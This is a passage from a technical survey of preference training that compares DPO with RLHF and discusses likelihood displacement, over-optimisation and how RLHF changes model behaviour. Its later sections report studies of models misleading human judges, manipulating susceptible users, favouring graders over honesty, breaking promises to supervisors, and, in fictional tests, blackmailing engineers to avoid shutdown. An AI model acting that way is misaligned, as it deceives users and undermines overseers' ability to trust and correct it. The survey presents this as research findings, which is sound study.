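The optimal policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one only if this sum is positive. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if that is true of every pair in the dataset.

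In the moon example, the reference model gives the poor response A a probability of 0.60 and the best response C only 0.10, a log-ratio of −1.79. At β = 1, the reward difference adds 2, so C becomes more probable than A. At β = 2, it adds only 1, which brings the log-ratio to −0.79. The optimal policy then produces A about twice as often as C, although people prefer C 88% of the time. The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved relative to the reference model, so it can fall while A remains more probable than C. The gradient also weakens as the policy moves towards the preferred response. With β = 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −50, which can occur with long responses, the weight on the pair starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.0007 by the time the two responses are equally probable.

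However, RLHF has the same optimum in this example and also favours A, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their condition shows when this shared optimum agrees with people's ranking. The algebra behind DPO works for any reference model that gives every response some probability, so violating the condition doesn't by itself give the two methods different optima. A violation does show that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy prefers what people prefer. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint to RLHF that makes the policy favour the chosen response.

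DPO and RLHF also differ in practice because β in DPO scales each update as well as setting how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters at several values of β and a fixed learning rate. In theory, a smaller β should let the policy drift further from the reference model. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values the policy hardly moved. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, and optimisers that adapt their step sizes partly hide the effect. Still, the same β may not let DPO and RLHF runs move equally far from the reference model.

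### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match their theorem's assumptions as closely as possible. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarisation data. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same roughly 93,000 comparisons, and had one extra layer to output a score.

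Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed. The offline runs used the original human-labelled pairs. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with ones written by people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates across three training runs:

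| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes when the two started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added almost ten points without new human labels, while a second pass over the original pairs added 2.5.

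The result could have come from summaries that happened to exploit biases in GPT-4o's judgments. To check this, Swamy and colleagues also measured the training objective, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty. An online round improved that objective too.

The online runs sampled all their summaries before training began, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes. The experiment therefore tests the value of new responses scored by a reward model, not the whole of RLHF. The online pairs also came from the extremes of 25 candidates, so the two summaries in a pair may have differed more in quality than those in the human-labelled pairs.

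### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

One explanation is that feedback on the policy's own responses is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes only from a reward model trained on the original comparisons. In principle, an algorithm could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the policy.

There is evidence against another explanation, that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. The explanation rests on the fact that the KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, which a fixed dataset may not contain. But earlier work added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the gap, and both methods in the Pythia experiments used the same form of regularisation.

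New samples might also make it easier to find a good policy, even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku puzzle, which is easier with more squares filled in even when the original clues already determine the answer. If this is right, more samples should help, but when they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

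Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the original comparisons, which came from many different models, with pairs that the SFT model generated and GPT-4o labelled. Online training after offline DPO still raised the smaller model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

The last explanation they reject is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The reward models did generalise better, but they were also better on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. For the smaller model, the average likelihood of the correct choice was 0.593 for the reward model, 0.567 for a policy fitted without a reference model, and 0.526 for DPO. Reward models may therefore generalise better, but that doesn't explain why they learn more than a policy from the same data.

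These tests don't show that the five factors have no effect, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they are not the whole story.

### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

One proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response takes a simpler function than writing one. For example, a model can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it must know which way to turn at every junction.

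A reward model and a policy of the same size can express equally complicated functions, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal under that rule. DPO instead searches among all the policies the network can express, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

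DPO does treat the policy's log-probabilities as a reward, but this doesn't make the task any simpler. To choose the next token, a policy must account for everything that could follow. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the token's value is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses that begin with s and a. The policy's score for each token is this value, apart from a constant shared by all tokens at that point. Even if r is a short rule, Q may be complicated, and DPO has to learn Q directly from the comparisons.

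Shi and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a constructed task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to find sparse solutions has an error of order k log(d)/n. If ten features out of 10,000 matter, the two numerators are 10,000 and about 92, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A reward model can therefore need far less data even when both models can express the right answer, although real preferences may not be so sparse.

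The evidence from summarisation is less direct. Swamy and colleagues had policies write several summaries and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best. A much smaller reward model did almost as well as one the size of the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that a fairly simple function is enough to judge summaries.

They also ran two tests designed to make judging a summary as hard as writing one, which should remove the advantage of online training. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, for which planning ahead hardly matters. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary that the model cannot see. Judging is then as hard as writing, because a judge that knew the hidden summary could copy it out. Online training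 scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L result has another plausible explanation. A reward model without access to the reference summary will probably predict ROUGE-L poorly, and training against an inaccurate reward model would fail to help under almost any theory. The two-word test is stronger evidence, although shorter responses also make it easier for the original pairs to cover the good ones.

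The hypothesis also implies that offline training should catch up if given unlimited data. But in a separate series of runs, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of comparisons increased. Swamy and colleagues infer that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

### On-policy samples and negative gradients

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage by how training changes the probabilities of responses. It distinguishes on-policy sampling, which is training on the current model's own responses, from a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad responses. PPO uses both, DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses uses neither.

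To test when fresh samples and DPO help, Tajwar and colleagues built tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. When the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference model rarely wrote, PPO did better with fresher samples, and DPO clearly beat SFT on the preferred responses. When the best response had the dataset's average length, neither fresher samples nor using DPO instead of SFT made much difference. Fresh samples helped more when most of the preference data consisted of short responses that the reference model seldom produced.

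Experiments on more realistic data gave similar results. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, fresher samples led to higher rewards for a Pythia model. DPO also beat SFT trained on the preferred responses, both on AlpacaFarm and with a larger Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons. In the length tasks where the best responses were rare, combining DPO with newly sampled pairs led to faster learning and better results than either offline DPO or PPO.

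Tajwar and colleagues connect these results to the mode-seeking behaviour of on-policy methods, which minimise the reverse KL. Negative gradients have a similar effect through the softmax. If each response has its own score, pushing one response down raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the moon example, an update that pushes down C raises A's score twice as much as B's, because A is twice as probable. This speeds up learning if the probable responses are good, but here it would favour A, the worst response.

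Negative gradients help explain why DPO beats SFT on preferred responses, but they can't explain the gap between online and offline DPO in the Pythia experiments, because both used the same loss. On-policy sampling could explain that gap, but Swamy and colleagues object that it helps only if the reward model judges new responses better than the policy could, and that advantage itself needs explaining.

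Their own results give some support to both accounts. In the main experiment, the offline pairs came from many other models, and online DPO from the SFT checkpoint led by 6.4 points. When the offline pairs came from the SFT model itself, the lead shrank to two points, 58.8% against 56.8%. This is the expected result if the advantage comes from on-policy sampling, because the offline pairs were now on-policy too. Easier judging alone does not obviously explain so large a drop, although the labels changed as well.

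The two-word test supports the other account. GPT-4o wrote those offline pairs, so fresh samples from the policy should have helped, but they added only 1.3 points. It seems likely that a reward model helps by learning to score responses more accurately from limited data, and that on-policy sampling helps by applying this scoring to the policy's own responses.

### Likelihood displacement

Neither account fully covers one way DPO can fail. Its loss can decrease even when both the preferred and the rejected response become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The responses that become more probable instead may be much worse.

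Suppose a model can answer a question with one of three tokens, and a person prefers "No" to "Never". The model's final matrix has one row of numbers for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the residual stream. The DPO gradient moves the residual stream along the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. In this invented case, the rows for "No" and "Never" are identical except for their first numbers, −2 and −3. The difference is 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere, so training increases the first number of the residual stream. If it rises by one while the rows stay fixed, the probabilities change as follows:

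| Token | First number in row | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 0.80 | −2 | 0.22 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.15 | −3 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.05 | +2 | 0.76 |

With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. This means "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but the model now usually answers "Yes". The rows for "No" and "Never" have almost everything in common, including whatever distinguishes them from "Yes", and subtracting one row from the other removes what they share.

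Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training each on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Some displacement was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes".

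The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to responses that complied with the requests.

Researchers disagree about what causes displacement. Tajwar and colleagues found that both responses became less probable when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, but that the preferred responses became more probable when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. They attributed the difference to model capacity and to the greater contrast between UltraFeedback's responses, which come from models of different ability. Razin and colleagues reply that displacement also occurs with one prompt and one-token answers, where limited capacity can hardly be the cause.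 Both groups agree that displacement is worse when the responses are similar. Results on UltraFeedback also vary. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which discusses UltraFeedback as an example of how such data arise, found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply on held-out test data.

Razin and colleagues use the model's hidden vectors to measure how similar the two responses in a pair are. For each response, they add up the final hidden vectors from which the model predicts the response's tokens. They then take the dot product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to keep the preferred responses probable. It is less certain that changing the loss helps. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20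 DPO variants in which none significantly outperformed the original.

Displacement may matter most where few answers are correct, because when a correct proof loses probability, most of the responses that could gain it are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to explain why several studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

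Continued on-policy training can correct such errors. A policy that answers "Yes" three times out of four will soon sample that answer, and a sound reward model will give it a low score. Offline DPO never evaluates "Yes", because the pair contains only "No" and "Never". A single batch of on-policy pairs isn't enough, since the policy can shift after sampling ends. This correction can't explain much of the online advantage in the Pythia experiments, where the policy wrote all its summaries before training started.

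## How does RLHF change what a model does?

People strongly prefer the responses of RLHF models to those of base models, and they usually prefer them to those of models that have had only SFT. The responses also tend to be longer and less varied. The reward model's score can keep rising after the quality of the responses has started to fall. SFT contributes to some of these changes, so the most informative studies compare a model before and after the preference stage alone.

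### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts like those customers sent. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt also contained a few examples of good answers. Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The small model was much better at doing what the prompt asked, although it had not learned more about the world.

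These comparisons combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also compared each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which helps to separate the two. The RLHF models did best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 without them, so both training stages contributed. RLHF also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reduced the drop.

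*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model to be both helpful and harmless, two goals that can conflict. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which was then treated as the worse reply in training. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal may be both the least harmful reply and the least helpful. A reward model trained on both kinds could learn both sets of preferences.

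The balance was still hard to get right. One policy recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure about their work. RLHF also made the smaller models worse at standard language tests but improved the zero-shot scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

### How many tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often a tuned model's choice of token differs from its base model's. The tuned model generated a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model ranked the possible next tokens given the same preceding text. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was tuned with SFT and RLHF, the chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

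The remaining 7.8% were largely stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and the openings of disclaimers, and were more common near the start of a response. The share was about 5% for Vicuna, a model built from the same base with SFT only. But the two models learned from different data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Lin and colleagues saw their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use. *LIMA* used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Lin and colleagues gave untuned base models a fixed prompt with three example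 answers, and GPT-4 scored the models' responses about as highly as those of some tuned models.

One problem with this argument is that the base model is given text that the tuned model has already steered. In a 300-token response, 7.8% is about 23 tokens. If the base model gave each of them a probability of one in 20, it would produce all of them about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A few early tokens can also determine the content of the rest of the response, including whether it helps with a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) began a base Llama 2 model's replies to harmful requests with the opening words of a refusal, and the share of harmful replies fell from about two thirds to a few per cent.

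Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If tuning raises the top token's probability from 40% to 99%, the token still ranks first and counts as unchanged, although the model has almost stopped using the alternatives.

Other studies dispute how much prompts and small datasets can achieve. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that, on established benchmarks, the three-example prompt performed worse than fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that models' scores on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks kept improving with more training examples, roughly following a power law. A few examples may be enough to teach a chat style, but they don't account for these gains. Both studies concern SFT, and neither tests how much of the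 effect of RLHF is stylistic.

### Longer answers

Longer responses are one stylistic change that researchers have traced to the preference stage. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT models with the same models after PPO on three sets of preference data and found that PPO made responses longer. When Singhal and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, most of the gain in reward disappeared in two of the three settings. They then ran PPO with a reward based only on length, and an AI judge found most of the same improvement over SFT as with the ordinary reward models.

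The judge's preference for longer answers may explain part of that result. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Uncorrected win rates can therefore overstate how much RLHF improves a model, although a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more of what the user needs.

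### Less varied answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) also separated the two stages. It sampled several responses to each prompt from SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured how much the responses differed in wording and meaning. RLHF greatly reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt, but it generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike the training data.

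Some loss of variety follows from the closed-form optimum, which shifts probability towards the responses with the highest rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second cause, that people tend to prefer familiar text. Among pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct, they tended to choose the one that a base model found more probable. If the reward contains an extra term α log π_ref(y) for familiarity, the optimum becomes

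π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is now the reward for everything else. Suppose the three answers to the moon prompt are equally good, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With α equal to β, the exponent is two, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The commonest answer gains although it is no better than the others.

Models may still be able to give rarer answers after RLHF. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without further training.

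The loss of variety can carry over to what people write with these models. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. That comparison includes the effects of SFT as well as RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compares models before and after both, but for calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

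### Over-optimisation

Every reward model makes mistakes, and training against it favours responses it overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

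The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the formula gives:

| KL divergence | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
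| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The gain is largest at d = exp(a/b − 1). Training past that point would shrink it, and by a KL divergence of 148 the policy would be no better than the original, though the decline would not show in the proxy's score.

Policies reached higher gold scores when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference model but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early.

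The gold model is itself a reward model, so these curves show how two models' scores diverge, not how people's judgements change. Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on human data, training two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons and optimising a policy against one. As the policy's score from that model rose, its score from the other lagged further behind. The scores diverged sooner when the reward models were small.

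If the proxy's errors are modest and independent of quality, choosing responses with higher proxy scores still improves quality, only more slowly than the scores suggest, so noise alone does not explain why the gold score falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when extreme errors are common enough, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the reference model, yet be no more useful than that model. When extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty continues to increase usefulness. They appeared to be that rare in the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, so they may not explain the falls that others have measured.

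Averaging several reward models helps only when they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality also rose and then fell with DPO and two related methods, often starting to fall before the model had seen the whole dataset once.

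### Wrong answers that convince people

The error can also come from the human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, all with known correct answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct.

After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the questions, the models had learned to select or invent supporting quotations and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

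Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but the reward depended on whether an answer looked right, and making an answer more convincing was apparently easier than making it correct. The effect should be largest when answers are hard to check, as they were here because of the time limits. An expert with a whole afternoon would presumably accept fewer of the wrong answers.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that even when only 2% of simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, is a related way to win approval.

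The same pressure can be useful when the check is better. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded it for also convincing a smaller verifier, which they repeatedly retrained on misleading solutions. People became better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

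### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning what tends to score well, a model might start to act on what it believes its grader wants. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves like one that serves its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

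One copy of a model was trained on thousands of synthetic documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing Python and users preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes Python the way the grader prefers in its documents, the model is sensitive to the grader. In other pairs of documents, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with fictional European law, or the grader was left out.

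Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The preference for the grader's side, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

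| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken promises at a rate close to this 87% before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but leadership's wish for honesty had no comparable effect. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

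When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please one party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that a model trained to please users favoured them over the grader. The size of the effect also varies between models. Training in reward hacking (cheating to raise the score) increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

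In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the main result with Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no such effect. The rise in o3 may therefore depend on the scale or kind of training. These results also do not show that RLHF makes models seek reward, because the grader in the o3 experiments was a program that scored code. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations, but they did not test this.

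### Why some traits spread

Part of the answer follows from the way GRPO scales rewards by the group's standard deviation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this to predict how behaviours will spread, with an equation like the one biologists use for natural selection. If p is the share of responses that show a behaviour, and these responses score g standard deviations above the alternatives, then the log-odds L = log(p/(1 − p)) grow at the rate

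dL/dt = κη g

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. If g stays the same, a behaviour takes as long to go from 1% to 50% of responses as from 50% to 99%. A slight preference for headings and bullet points in the reward model could therefore fill nearly every answer with them, given enough training.

The same rule predicts how the average reward R changes. The share pᵢ of each response changes at the rate κη pᵢ(rᵢ − R)/σ, where rᵢ is the response's reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying by rᵢ and summing over the responses gives dR/dt = κησ. In the moon example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, σ starts at 0.67. When the policy always gives the best answer, σ is zero and the average reward stops rising.

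Beam's developers fitted κη on a single run, then used only the SFT checkpoint to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They then used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed rigid templates and unnecessary formatting. Even rare habits of the SFT model matter for RLHF because the policy learns from whatever it samples.

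Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, if the amount of computing stays the same. Working out what the grader will reward is one such strategy, because it can earn reward in every environment, while a trick for passing one kind of test earns reward only on that test.

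*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied the training must be before that reasoning dominates. Plotted on logarithmic axes, this threshold is almost a straight line. Developers often broaden training to stop a model from relying on narrow shortcuts, but the added variety could also make reasoning about reward dominate.

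### Carry-over to new situations

Good behaviour learned in chat doesn't always carry over to settings where a model acts on its own. In a set of fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training. At the time, most of Anthropic's training data for helpful and harmless behaviour came from ordinary chat-based RLHF without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but didn't prepare the models to act on their own. Adding tool definitions to the reinforcement learning environments substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

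Most of their other experiments used SFT, which was quicker to repeat. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
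| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much more when the model also explained its reasons. In one dataset, the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. This data still worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of alignment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

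Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they chose example responses by the scores of the reward model used for RLHF than when they had another model check whether each response had avoided the unethical option. They believe the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios, which suggests that RLHF against it would have had the same weakness.

Training on documents can change a model's behaviour without any examples of the model in conversation. Training on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

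Reinforcement learning can also produce this kind of carry-over directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a dataset of realistic situations that reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, and added a small amount of it to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mix. OpenAI reports that the resulting models were better aligned, even well beyond the situations in the dataset, than models with the same starting point and amount of training.

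How a model generalizes from alignment tuning also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, before any alignment tuning. Two models that then received identical tuning could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

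## How does a reward for an output change attention?

A reward changes attention through backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's output. Training makes an attention head give a token more weight if the information copied from that token favours rewarded responses more than the head's average output does. This effect is strongest for tokens the head already attends to. A model can also reach the same reward without any change in its attention patterns.

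### From the response to the scores

Suppose the policy answers the moon prompt and the answer earns a positive advantage A. The policy gradient multiplies A by the gradient of each response token's log-probability. Apart from some rescaling by normalisation layers, the update then travels backwards through the model in five steps:

1. At each position in the response, the gradient on the sampled token's output score is A times one minus its probability. For every other token in the vocabulary, it is −A times that token's probability.
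2. The model's final matrix combines these numbers into one vector, the direction in which the residual stream at that position should move.
3. Because the residual stream is a sum, this vector reaches every head and MLP layer that added something at that position. Later layers that read a head's output send back further terms.
4. Inside a head, the dot product of the arriving vector with a token's converted value measures how much more weight on that token would help. The softmax turns these numbers into gradients on the query-key scores.
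5. The gradients on the scores become gradients on the queries and keys, and then on the matrices that produce them.

If the advantage is negative, every sign reverses. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the last two steps for ordinary next-token training. The rule for the scores holds for any loss (*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, 2025), so it also covers a reward.

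### The gradient for one head

Take a model that can give only two answers. The preferred one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. A single head reads the prompt, giving token i the weight aᵢ. Let cᵢ be the token's contribution, meaning how far its value would raise the preferred answer's score above the other's if the head read nothing else. The probability of the preferred answer is then

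p = σ(z), where z = Σ aᵢcᵢ

so z is the attention-weighted average of the contributions. The expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p).

Let sᵢ be the head's score for token i before the softmax. Raising sᵢ increases aᵢ at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ). It also lowers the weight of every other token j at the rate aᵢaⱼ, because the weights must still sum to one. The effect on z is therefore aᵢcᵢ minus aᵢ times the sum of all the aⱼcⱼ, which is aᵢ(cᵢ − z). Multiplying the two derivatives gives

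gradient on sᵢ = p(1 − p) aᵢ (cᵢ − z)

A token's score rises only if its contribution is above the average contribution of the tokens the head already attends to, so a helpful token can lose weight if the head is attending to a more helpful one.

Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, shows that this has the form of a policy gradient with a baseline. It matches the average policy gradient for a head that picks one token at random, with probability aᵢ, and receives cᵢ as its reward. Backpropagation computes this average exactly, without sampling.

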